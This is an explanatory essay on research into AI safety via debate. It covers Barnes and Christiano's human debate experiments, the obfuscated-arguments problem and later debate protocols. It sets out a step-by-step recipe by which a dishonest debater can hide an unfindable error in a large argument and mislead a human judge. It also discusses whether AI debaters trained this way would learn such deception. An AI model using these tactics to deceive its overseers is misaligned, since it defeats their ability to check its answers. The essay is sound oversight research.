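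Barnes and colleagues had not tested this method when they described it in February 2020, and a reader soon found a loophole. A blind guess between two answers is right half the time, so any team with less than a 50% chance of winning should make a challenge, whether or not its opponent has done anything wrong. In the version Barnes and Christiano described in December, the teammate saw the debate only up to the original statement and then answered the cross-examination questions, so nobody had to guess between two answers. This gave debaters a reason to leave their teammates clear notes about what they meant.

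Using real copies would create a different difficulty. An evasive Alice needs all her copies to give the same convenient answer without Bob being able to predict it, but Bob is a copy of the same model and can predict any answer they could coordinate on. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose if they choose different moves and can't coordinate secretly. They thought cross-examination might have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, and that AI training might therefore be unstable.

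### Looping

The team also needed a way to choose the next round's topic that didn't leave the choice to the dishonest debater. If one of the two debaters were instead picked at random to choose each time, Alice could ask the same question whenever she was picked, and the debate might never reach a point the judge could settle. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

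Barnes and Christiano solved this by requiring debaters to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. After each round, both debaters said whether they were willing to do so. If only one was willing, that debater chose. If both were, one of them was selected at random to choose. If neither was, the debate ended and the judge decided.

Suppose a win earns 100 points and each choice deducts 2. If Bob knows where Alice's mistake is and needs ten choices to reach it, he wins 100 points, loses 20 and finishes 80 ahead. If Bob has made no mistake, Alice can use ten choices without finding one, and she then loses both the debate and 20 points. This scoring favours honesty as long as the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

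### Overconfident probabilities

Debaters often need to say how likely something is, and picking a winner by whose answer looks better rewards overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Bob says 98% and Alice says 99.99%. If the claim turns out to be true, Alice's answer looks better, so she wins 98% of the time. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to overstate their confidence.

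Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters their best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. One such rule scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If Alice gives a claim a 99.99% chance of being true and Bob gives it 98%, she scores about 0.02 more than Bob when it is true and about 5.3 less when it is false. Over 100 such claims, she would gain about 2 points relative to Bob on the 98 true ones and lose about 10.6 on the two false ones.

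A single probability for each claim can still misrepresent what a debater believes. Suppose Alice relies on claims A and B, and Bob is sure that exactly one of them is false but doesn't know which. If he gives each a 50% chance of being true, he seems to allow a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore made later answers depend on earlier ones. Bob could say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that, if A is true, B is certainly false. This let him state his belief accurately, though he still couldn't tell the judge which claim was false.

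### A call for dishonest debaters

In August 2020, Barnes publicly invited people to try to beat the rules. She wanted testers who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. They would face trained honest debaters. OpenAI offered these debaters $30 an hour, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. The questions were mostly harder ones from the first few sections of *Thinking Physics*, plus a few probability and statistics puzzles. Judges selected through Mechanical Turk would have five minutes to judge the final round.

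Barnes planned to begin with a few testers and fix any flaws in the experiment itself. If the debate rules still worked, she would make the test harder, perhaps by recruiting more people or offering prizes for winning dishonestly. She expected honest debaters to win if they understood why their answers were good and had practised a little.

The team never published figures that would test this prediction. Neither the February writeup nor the December post gives the number of debates or the percentage of correct verdicts under any version of the rules, so outsiders cannot tell how close judges came to the 90% target. In December, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often hide a fatal error where it was very hard to find, and that they had no way to fix this.

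## The failure that could not be fixed, 2020

Barnes encountered this failure before the team named it, while arguing both sides of a practice debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Their list of her beliefs at the time shows how an honest debater can be fairly sure that an argument is wrong and still be unable to rebut it.

### The Bernoulli debate

Barnes, as the honest debater, thought both pipes must squirt water equally far if there is no friction. If one jet went further, its water would carry extra energy that came from nowhere, which could drive a perpetual motion machine. Any sound argument for unequal jets would therefore have to rely on friction or another energy loss.

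As the dishonest debater, she argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure:

1. If a fluid loses no energy and stays at the same height, its pressure is lower where it flows faster.
2. By this principle, the pressure is higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. So the water from that pipe goes further.

Nothing in this argument involves a loss of energy, so Barnes was fairly sure it was wrong. But she couldn't say which step failed, because she believed the principle, she believed that higher pressure makes water squirt further, and the principle seemed to her to imply a difference in pressure.

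Barnes argued both sides, so they were equal in knowledge and skill. Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that debaters might read each other's internal computations. Here the honest side already had complete access to the dishonest side's thoughts, but it didn't help.

A judge might have ruled for the honest side because the perpetual motion argument seemed simpler and more convincing. Barnes and colleagues did not accept this as a solution, because they doubted judges could compare whole arguments in subjects they don't understand.

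The Bernoulli argument is only a few steps long. Barnes lost to it because she didn't understand it well enough, and she might have found the mistake after some time with a textbook. But an honest debater who understands every step he checks could still lose to a much larger argument, because he can't check every step. Barnes and Christiano defined the problem this way in December.

### The definition

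Under Barnes and Christiano's definition, both debaters know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is wrong. The argument also has to meet three conditions:

- A small number of flawed steps make it invalid.
- It is so large that a debater who explores it in any simple way, such as picking branches at random, will probably miss them.
- Neither debater knows where they are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

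Judges could reject such arguments if they could recognise them, so the second half of the definition describes honest arguments that look the same. In these cases, both debaters know that the conclusion is right. The argument is again conjunctive, so a few flaws anywhere would invalidate it, and again too large for a random search to find them. The dishonest debater claims that it contains enough flaws to invalidate it, but that she can't tell where they are.

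The problem also requires that Bob, the honest debater, can't convince the judge that a debater as able as Alice, his dishonest opponent, would have found any mistake in his argument. If he could, then when Alice insisted that his long, correct argument contained a mistake somewhere but failed to produce one, her failure would be strong evidence that he was right. Bob may be unable to convince the judge because the argument really is too tangled for Alice to search, or because he doesn't know whether she would have found a mistake. Or he may know from long experience with similar problems that she would have, but have no way to turn that experience into an argument the judge can follow.

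This last condition determines which of Barnes and Christiano's own examples are dangerous.

### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for these arguments. Alice doesn't have to know where the truth lies, or even whether her answer is wrong:

1. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong.
2. Make sure it is substantial enough to support her answer if it is false and the judge assumes it anyway.
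3. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that her answer follows from it.
5. Repeat the procedure for whatever Bob disputes.

Bob would attack the subclaim if he knew it was false, and the step from it to Alice's answer if he knew it was true. Because the odds are 50%, he has to guess. If he guesses wrong, Alice spends the rest of the debate defending something true. Meanwhile, she collects false but relevant claims that the judge lets her assume, which make it easy to support a false answer.

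A version in formal logic shows exactly where the error goes. Let F be Alice's false answer. She picks some statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A implies F

In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Since F is false, statement (2) is false if A is true, and statement (1) is false if A is false. Exactly one of them is false, and it is equally likely to be either.

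If Bob disputes (1), Alice picks another statement B that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims:

- (1.1) B implies A
- (1.2) (B implies A) implies A

If he disputes (2), she does the same with a statement C:

- (2.1) C implies (A implies F)
- (2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

Statements (1.2) and (2.2) are each half of a proof by cases. "(B implies A) implies A" is logically equivalent to "if B is false, then A". So Alice defends A by claiming that it holds if B is true and also if B is false. She defends "A implies F" in the same way, using C.

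Only one of the four leaves is false, whichever of the three statements are true:

| A | B | C | The false leaf | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | (2.1) | 1/4 |
| True | Either | False | (2.2) | 1/4 |
| False | True | Either | (1.1) | 1/4 |
| False | False | Either | (1.2) | 1/4 |

In the top row, A is true and F is false, so "A implies F" is false. C is true, so (2.1) is an implication from something true to something false, which makes it false. Statement (2.2) is true because it starts from (2.1), and an implication that starts from a falsehood counts as true. Statements (1.1) and (1.2) both end in A, which is true, so they are true as well. The other rows work the same way. The probabilities are exactly 1/4 as long as learning about A gives the debaters no information about B or C.

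The pattern continues at any depth. When Alice splits a true claim by cases, both parts are true, and when she splits a false one, exactly one part is false. After ten levels the tree has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, one of which is false. Bob has to guess right ten times in a row to reach it, so his chance is 1 in 1,024. The complete tree would need 1,023 statements like A, B and C, but a debate follows a single path, so Alice has to think of only ten.

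Alice and Bob began by disagreeing completely about F, but in the last round they barely disagree about the final leaf. Alice says it is certainly true, and Bob, if he is honest, has to say it is 99.9% likely to be true.

Like the search for a missing string, this example proves that an error can hide this way, but it doesn't show that Alice could hide one in a real subject. She needs a supply of statements that neither debater can settle. In logic, these can be about anything, since any statement can imply any other. But a judge listening to an argument about icebergs will expect each subclaim to be relevant to icebergs.

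### A number that is hard to factor

Barnes and Christiano's next example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself.

Bob says the number has factors. Computers can quickly test whether a number is prime without finding its factors, and this number fails such a test. To show that the test is reliable, Bob offers a proof in two parts: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that any number that fails the test has factors.

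Alice says it has none. She picks a number X and claims:

1. No prime factor is smaller than X.
2. No prime factor is larger than X.

Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could factor the number. Each correct objection would halve the range that contains a factor, so he would find the factor after roughly a thousand.

Barnes and Christiano have Alice choose X so that her two claims seem equally likely to be true. Taken literally, this means Bob can't pick the wrong claim in the first round. The natural choice for X is the square root of RSA-2048, but one factor is below it and the other is above it, so both claims would be false. Bob's trouble starts in the next round, when Alice splits the numbers below the square root. Only one of those numbers is a factor, so only one of her new claims is false.

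Alice can also make the same complaint about Bob's proof, saying that it contains a mistake but she doesn't know where. If the debaters keep expanding either argument, they reach a step that one of them calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. That step is always correct in Bob's argument, and in Alice's it is wrong only on the rare occasions when the debaters reach a factor.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble, because the two arguments are so different. Bob might be able to persuade the judge that finding a mistake in his proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then count in his favour, while his failure to find a factor would count for very little. Barnes made the same point to Filan, adding that the proof is not very long. A reader of the December post asked why the judge couldn't check every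 step of it. So the example meets every part of the definition except the last condition, and judges could learn to recognise and reject arguments like Alice's.

They expected practical cases to be less clear. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so a debater's failure to find a mistake is not always good evidence that there isn't one.

### The physics trees

Barnes and Christiano thought the problem was real for the physics questions. As far as they could tell, for every one they had been studying, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. They published three such argument trees, for questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

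Each node in these trees is a question with an honest answer and a dishonest one. The dishonest answers to the questions below a node are supposed to add up to the dishonest answer at that node. The argument fails if they don't add up at some node, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest answer to the same question. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the failure without going over every node. At the early splits, they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained it.

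One reader noticed that the probabilities the honest debater had given in the ball tree matched those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and therefore doubted every part equally. From his knowledge of physics, the honest debater could tell only that the answer was wrong. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw, and Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically.

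For comparison, Barnes and Christiano published two unfinished honest trees. One already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The other, for a question called "Three bergs", had more than 20 nodes and reached a leaf in only one branch. They thought the honest debater would probably lose if the debate ended at one of its nodes. He would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

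So the honest arguments were long and conjunctive too, which put heavy demands on the judge. Here is how quickly small doubts add up over 60 steps, if each step is independent of the others and all of them have to be right:

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 60 are right |
|---|---|
| 96% | 9% |
| 99% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

In the honest trees, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100% and 96%. Alice can therefore accept that each of Bob's steps is very probably right and still claim that his conclusion is probably wrong. The judge has to settle the debate by deciding whether 96% is too low for a single step.

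Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a leaf to favour the honest debater. Their scoring rule helps explain why. If scores depend on the logarithm of the stated probability, and Bob says 99.9% where Alice says 96%, the judge should expect Bob to score higher only if they think the claim is more than about 98.9% likely to be true. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to ask of a judge. A layperson who has just learned what displacement means may well be unable to tell a 96% claim about it from a 99% one.

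### Why the judge can't tell them apart

In both kinds of debate, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it probably contains no flaw, and another who says it probably does. Checking some of the leaves doesn't help much. If one leaf in 1,024 is false, a judge who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding it, so she will usually find nothing wrong with the dishonest argument, just as she would with an honest one.

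Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might identify the dishonest argument. One is that Alice made up her argument to defend an answer she was given, so it isn't the reason she believes anything. But an honest expert's argument often isn't the real reason for his belief either. He may have reached his answer with shortcuts he trusts from experience, and to convince a layperson he has to justify those shortcuts or argue the whole case without them. The other is that Alice's argument is long, complicated and conjunctive, but the honest trees were too.

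Part of the difficulty is that the concepts that let an expert reach an answer quickly may be useless for finding a flaw in an argument built from other concepts. In the Bernoulli debate, Barnes used conservation of energy to get the answer at once, but it didn't help her identify which claim about pressure was wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that supports such confidence in steps a layperson can check.

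Barnes and Christiano found examples of the same tactic in free-text debates as well as structured ones, including a free-text debate in which each debater took a turn explaining while the other asked questions. They were less sure how much the tactic helped in free-text debates, because a dishonest debater can also win there by evading questions or deliberately misreading them.

The problem can also arise without two opponents. Christiano had earlier proposed iterated amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who splits a question into parts and gets help with each part from an earlier version of the model. Barnes wrote in the comments that the equivalent failure in amplification is splitting a question into parts that include some the model doesn't know how to answer. Some of these splits lead to a wrong answer, and the developers can't always tell them from good ones without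 working through the whole tree of sub-questions.

### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

Readers of the December post suggested repairs. One of them first tried to summarize the finding by saying that an expert can generally make a case for a false claim that doesn't immediately look suspect and whose flaw an equally competent expert can't identify. Barnes thought this was a great summary, except that the case only has to avoid looking suspect to the judge. The honest expert may find it suspicious but still loses if he can't explain why.

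The same reader proposed that the honest debater start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that the debater's reasons might be of a kind that debate handles badly. For example, he may have solved many physics problems and found that this approach makes them messy while another keeps them clean. She told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy because energy arguments are generally simpler than arguments about forces, but that in a debate about quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

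Debate has a standard way to handle a claim such as "this approach has usually worked". Bob can say how well it worked on each half of the problems he has seen, and Alice can dispute either figure. They can then keep splitting the disputed half until they reach a single problem, which the judge can check. But a trained model is unlikely to remember how well a rule of thumb did on each of its training examples, so neither debater would know which half to dispute. The debate about whether the argument is suspicious would run into the same difficulty as the original debate.

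The proposal could still work when the honest debater can put his suspicion into words, as with RSA-2048, but in the physics debates he often had little more than intuition about the subject.

### Learning which intuitions to trust

Barnes and Christiano assumed that people know things in broadly two ways, by reasoning step by step and by finding patterns in data. Debate checks the reasoning, and Christiano had been working on another method for the patterns, which he and others called "learning the prior" and later "imitative generalization".

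Barnes explained it to Filan with pictures of dogs. In the training pictures, every husky happens to be standing in snow. An ordinary model may learn that snow means husky and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. Under imitative generalization, the developers search for a set of written instructions that people could use to label the pictures. They score each set in two ways:

- how plausible people find the instructions before seeing any pictures
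- how well people label the training pictures when they follow them

The instruction "Label it a husky if there is snow" does well on the training pictures, but people who know roughly what dogs are will find it implausible. "Label it a husky if it is grey, fluffy and looks like a wolf" does well on the pictures and is also plausible. People then use the winning instructions to label new pictures, and a model learns to imitate their labelling.

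In a debate about physics, the instructions might include a rule about when to think in terms of energy and when in terms of forces. The developers would go through the data once, and debaters could then appeal to the rule without arguing about every example behind it.

For any serious subject, the instructions would be far too long for one person to read, so people would need help from something like debate to assess them. The instructions would also have to be about as easy to train as a neural network while still being understandable to a person, which Barnes called the core difficulty. She told Filan that none of the versions they had in mind seemed likely to work yet, though the direction seemed right to her.

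### Writing everything down first

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, suggested a simpler repair. Before the debate, each debater writes out a detailed argument in language the judge can understand, and each reads the other's. During the debate, they may quote short passages. If Bob quotes a statement and says it has no support, Alice has to point to the sentences that support it. Schulman expected that the honest debater would always find either a contradiction or an unsupported statement.

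Barnes replied that this does work, and that it was close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice. It also asks little of the judge, who reads only the quoted passages. But it works only if the argument is short enough to write down. Alice's ten-level tree has 1,024 leaves, so she could write it all out and Bob could go through it line by line, but a 200-level tree would be too large for any computer to write out.

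Schulman's rules also give up debate's main advantage, because the time a debate takes grows with the length of the complete argument instead of one path through it. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that if the developers can go through every step, they don't need an elaborate debate. They could have both debaters write out their arguments, then check every line with a model trained to imitate a human checker.

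### From PSPACE to MA

Barnes described the limitation of Schulman's repair in terms of complexity theory, saying that it gives "MA, not PSPACE as originally hoped". MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who can find any proof, gives Arthur a single written proof. Arthur has only polynomial time and access to randomness, and he checks the proof, perhaps by testing parts of it at random.

A yes-or-no question is in MA if Arthur can rely on this procedure. When the answer is yes, he must accept some proof of polynomial length with probability at least two thirds. When the answer is no, the probability that he accepts must be at most one third, whatever proof Merlin gives him. He can make the chance of error as small as he likes by repeating the check.

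MA is therefore much like NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short, checkable proofs, except that the checker may use randomness. Many theorists suspect that the two classes are the same. Both lie inside PSPACE, the class that debate could decide under the 2018 theorem, and PSPACE lies inside NEXP, the class that debate could decide with cross-examination.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, "we can only trust conclusions in MA", the class of problems for which a randomized polynomial-time checker can verify a written proof. Bob can catch Alice reliably only if he can find her mistake with the computation he has. If he knows no shortcut, he has to check all of her argument or a random sample of it, and a checker with the same resources could check a written proof the same way. The alternating moves extended what the 2018 judge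 could decide from NP to PSPACE only because a debater with unlimited computation chose each one.

The researchers had wanted a mechanism that would favour the correct answer whenever a model could find it efficiently, so that a model recommending a plan would also have to reveal the consequences it expected. They now thought debate could be trusted with a large argument only if checking steps at random would find a flaw, either because the argument was still small enough or because it would stay correct unless many of its steps were wrong.

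"Small" here is relative to the computation spent on training. In the ten-level tree, random choices reach the false leaf about once in 1,024 debates, so training on millions of debates would catch Alice thousands of times. With 200 levels, it would almost certainly never catch her. Debate could therefore still help people check arguments too large to follow unaided, but it would not let them trust an exponentially large one.

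Barnes and Christiano thought that being limited to MA had caused serious problems in the human debates and might do the same for AI systems, though they admitted the complaint might seem academic. They reasoned that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. To supervise systems that make such decisions, they wrote, researchers would have to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or a reason to trust what models learn from data without checking it in each debate.

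## How much the human experiments establish

Barnes and Christiano drew a serious conclusion about debate from a small body of evidence. How well the evidence supports it depends on which of three claims is in question:

- Existence: there are obfuscated arguments about ordinary questions, as well as about missing strings and prime factors.
- Frequency: a dishonest debater can often build one.
- Emergence in training: AI systems that train by debate will discover such arguments and earn rewards for them.

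Barnes and Christiano wrote that a dishonest debater "can often" create an obfuscated argument, and they thought it was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They were much more tentative about training, writing that the limitation behind the problem "might be a significant obstacle" for machine learning too.

In April 2021, Barnes played down even the claims about people, telling Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this. They had made up some of these arguments, "eyeballed them", and decided that someone who practised would probably get good at it. This made her pessimistic about debate, but she didn't think the team's evidence should necessarily convince other people.

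### Existence

The main evidence that obfuscated arguments exist is the three published physics trees. Each defends an answer that the team considered wrong, so if the team was right, each contains an error. But an argument only counts as obfuscated if an equally able expert can't find the error and the argument looks honest to the judge. The only evidence on both points is the team's impression, though Barnes said she would be excited to see someone test other experts systematically.

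One good case is enough to prove that obfuscated arguments exist, so three trees would be plenty if someone had checked them. An experimenter could easily check a tree by giving it to ten physicists, telling them that the conclusion is false, and seeing how many find the error in an hour. If most found it, the tree would show only that its author hadn't looked hard enough.

The Bernoulli debate has a similar weakness. Barnes argued both sides, so no second person tried to find the mistake. Another person might have found it, just as a second reader usually finds the error in a trick proof that 1 equals 2.

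One commenter wondered whether the finding was peculiar to physics, which can't be determined from the experiments because all the published trees are about mechanics. Still, the claim that obfuscated arguments exist is the easiest of the three to believe. The formal examples prove it for artificial questions, and mathematicians have sometimes overlooked errors in proofs for years. It would be surprising if errors were never as hard to find in arguments about ordinary subjects.

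### Frequency

The team published no rate to support a claim that obfuscation happens often. Besides the trees, Barnes and Christiano linked to three free-text debates in which a debater used the tactic. Because cruder tactics were also available in those debates, the transcripts show that people used obfuscation, but not that it won them debates they would otherwise have lost. The structured rules prevented many of the cruder tactics, which should make the effect easier to isolate, but the team didn't report how often obfuscation worked under those rules either.

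The choice of questions probably made the tactic look more common than it is. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions without a simple, decisive argument for the right answer. When a question has such an argument, Bob can give the judge a short case that she can check in full, and Alice's long one will look suspicious beside it. Leaving those questions out was sensible, because people hardly need debate to answer them, but they are also the ones on which obfuscation would be hardest. The tactic's success on every question the team studied is therefore weak evidence about physics questions in general.

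The debaters weren't typical either. Several people who took part in many of the debates also helped the researchers think through problems with the rules, and Barnes had advertised for testers who believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. Using such debaters is a good way to find a weakness, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how often debaters would exploit that weakness without being told where to look.

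The honest side may also have underperformed. In the notes to the unfinished honest tree for "Three bergs", its author admits not having thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available. With more preparation, honest debaters might have found arguments that rested on several independent lines of evidence, so that one doubtful step didn't undermine the whole argument.

The best reason to believe the frequency claim is that Barnes and Christiano's recipe is general. Nothing in it is specific to physics. Alice needs a supply of relevant subclaims that neither debater can settle, and the odds on each don't have to be exactly even. Suppose that exactly one part of her argument is false at every split, and that Bob loses if he ever pursues a true part. The table shows how his chance of reaching the error depends on how well he chooses:

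| Chance that Bob chooses correctly at each split | Chance of reaching the error after 10 splits | After 20 splits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 3% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

A debater who is right nine times out of ten still loses about two out of three debates with ten splits. The tactic therefore works even against opponents who know a good deal about the subject, as long as the argument is deep enough. It fails when Bob is almost always right, as he might be if Alice's argument happens to match his own understanding of the subject.

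Whether dishonest debaters can "often" do this therefore depends mostly on how reliably an expert can tell which part of a false argument contains the error. Nobody had measured this, though the experimenters could have recorded it in every structured debate. Without that measurement, the frequency claim is a reasonable guess about what a practised debater could do, supported by a plausible method and some hand-made examples.

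### Emergence in training

The experiments provide the least evidence about training. The team gave one person a wrong answer to defend, but in debate training nobody assigns a model a wrong answer. For obfuscated arguments to emerge there, a model would have to start defending wrong answers without being told to, and keep winning with them.

Irving and colleagues had a good reason for assigning a liar in experiments, because if the honest side can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy and a debater trained to play optimally will be honest. But if a liar can usually win on some kind of question, the rewards there no longer favour the truth.

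That still leaves open whether training would find the winning lie. Irving and colleagues treated the best strategy and what training finds as separate questions, and they described one way that dishonesty could return even after training had removed it:

1. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws.
2. Since neither of them lies any more, they forget how to expose lies.
3. One of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

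Developers can sometimes break such a cycle by keeping earlier versions of the debaters as opponents. This works if an earlier version knew how to expose the lie, but it wouldn't help against an obfuscated argument that no version could refute.

A model might also be better at the tactic than a person. Barnes raised this as a difficulty for further experiments with people, who may not be naturally good at it. Building a convincing tree by hand is slow because a person has to keep inventing subclaims that sound relevant and are about as likely to be true as false. A language model can produce plausible subclaims quickly, and training would reward the ones that win debates, whether or not the model had any notion of hiding an error.

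The human experiments are more useful as a warning than as reassurance. Filan suggested that if people can break a set of rules, AI systems surely can too, and asked how anyone could gain confidence from people failing to break them. Barnes did not expect to be able to give strong assurance, but she hoped to improve a little on a list of failed attacks by finding principled arguments that a rule excludes a whole class of strategies.

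But people may be poor stand-ins for the honest debater too. Barnes suggested to Filan that people may discard their reasoning after reaching a conclusion because keeping it hasn't been very useful to them. Debate rewards a model for explaining its reasoning convincingly, so a trained debater might have better access to its own reasons than a human expert does. If so, it might also be better at saying which step of an opponent's argument conflicts with what it knows. It matters whether training improves Bob's ability to find errors as fast as it improves Alice's ability to hide them, but debates between people can't show this.

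Rohin Shah was similarly uncertain. In *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, a January 2021 issue of his newsletter, he described the physics debates as several examples of a known theoretical issue arising in practice. But in his own comments he was not sure he expected it to be a problem in practice. He thought researchers might be able to handle it with the techniques they use for robustness (making machine learning systems behave well on unusual or hostile inputs), though he did not say which ones. He called himself "very confused" about how the two problems interact.

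### Which failures theory had foreseen

Obfuscated arguments were one of about a dozen problems the team encountered. The table compares these problems with the complexity results in the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, and with the hopes and worries listed in its informal discussion.

| Failure in the experiments | Counterpart in the complexity results | Raised informally in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
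| Evasive answers | None | No |
| Judges losing track of objections | None | Yes: judges who can follow only a few statements at a time |
| One side controlling the framework | None | Partly: an advantage for whoever moves first |
| True claims with a misleading implication | None | Partly: advice to punish misleading statements |
| Claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false | None | No |
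| Shifting meanings | The limit on how much the judge can read | Partly: lies that adapt during the debate |
| Looping and forced draws | None | Partly: stalling, and debates that never settle |
| Overconfident probabilities | None | Partly: stated confidence levels and graded scores |
| Answers that depend on one another | None | Partly: doubts about combining lines of evidence |
| Flaws that neither debater can find | The assumption of unlimited computing power | Partly: debaters who fall short of optimal play |
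| Careless judges | None | Partly: biased judges |
| Questions with more than one reasonable answer | None | No |
| No way to copy a human debater | None | No |

Only two of the thirteen have a counterpart in the complexity results. The one for shifting meanings concerns the length of the debate. A computer can work out who should win any debate by trying every possible sequence of moves, one at a time, using only about as much memory as one transcript takes up. So if the judge can read only short transcripts, debate cannot settle questions that need much more memory than a short transcript takes up.

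Barnes and colleagues showed how this limit could lead to ambiguity. Suppose a computer runs for 2ⁿ steps, and the contents of its memory are too long for the judge to read. Alice claims a false final state and describes the halfway state vaguely. Bob can work out the halfway state that follows from the start and one that would lead to Alice's final state. The two differ in at least one binary digit, so he asks her what that digit is. Either answer contradicts one half of her account, and he disputes that half.

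After another round or two, the disputed stretch begins and ends with states that Alice has described only vaguely. Exponentially many midpoints may fit some version of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some version of the end, even if none fits both. Bob cannot find out which half is wrong by asking any feasible number of questions.

The match with the physics debates is loose. "The iceberg" had only a few likely meanings, and a single question could often have shown which one the debater intended. The ambiguity caused trouble because the debaters had so little room to explain themselves. The team doesn't seem to have predicted the problem from the theory. Barnes told Filan that it first came up when a debater used "the iceberg" in two senses. Complexity theory then helped the team explain the failure and led them to cross-examination as a fix.

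An experiment in 2018 had given an earlier hint. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which digit a handwritten image showed. The programs took turns revealing one pixel at a time, six in total, to a third program that acted as judge. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest side won only 74.4%. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Irving and colleagues concluded that a liar does much better if the lie can change from one part of the game to another. Alice also changes her lie in this way when she uses a vague word.

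Unlocatable flaws were more predictable from theory, since the 2018 theorem explicitly assumes unlimited computing power. But people who knew about this assumption didn't always take it into account. In February 2020, Barnes and colleagues cited the 2018 proofs and wrote that they were fairly confident debate would "work fine for formal mathematics". The same writeup includes the case of the missing string, a formal question on which debate fails.

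Evasion, careless judging and unclear questions can't occur in the complexity results, where the judge is an algorithm that follows its procedure exactly, every question has one right answer, and debaters can't pretend to misunderstand. These three failures don't matter equally for AI systems. Barnes and Christiano considered arguments over what a question meant to be mostly an artifact of their experiment. Careless judging will persist wherever people judge, or wherever a model learns to imitate careless people. Evasion would be as useful to an AI debater as it was to a human one.

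The informal discussion in the 2018 paper touches on nine of the thirteen failures, more than the theorem covers, though often only in general terms. Several of its suggestions resemble what the team later did. Irving and colleagues proposed simultaneous moves to remove any advantage from going first, and independent tests to identify better judges. They also suggested replacing a win or loss with a graded score, because a debater who cares only about winning may take risks that make the answer worse on average.

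By December 2020, the team had rules or workarounds for everything in the table except flaws that neither debater can find.

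## Protocols and limits proved since 2023

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano made an exception for arguments that stay correct unless many of their steps are wrong, because a debater can find a flaw in such an argument by checking steps at random. Theorists have since made this exception precise and designed protocols that work when an honest argument can survive a few errors. In 2026 they proved that, under a common assumption about human judgment, no protocol can do much better.

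In all the debates below, Alice proposes an answer and argues for it, and Bob checks her argument. Either of them may be dishonest.

### Writing out every step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out her whole argument. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes down her reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
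3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice wins.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She tells Alice to collect the published studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that ran for at least six weeks, and combine the results. Alice records her reason for including or excluding each study. If Bob thinks Alice has excluded a sound study, he points to that decision, and the judge looks only at that study.

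If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her written steps is wrong, and Bob can find it by checking them all. Unlimited computing power doesn't help her, because she still has to commit to a list of steps that Bob can check. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, only a little more than it takes to work out the answer. The number of human judgments doesn't depend on the argument's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues called this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

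This is close to the repair Schulman suggested in 2020. Like his, it works only within MA, the class of problems with a complete written argument that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted that limit and showed that people have to check very little within it.

Human judgments also vary from person to person, so a second version of the protocol has Alice state how likely a person is to agree with each step. She might say that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in a study. If Bob disputes this, the developers ask a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

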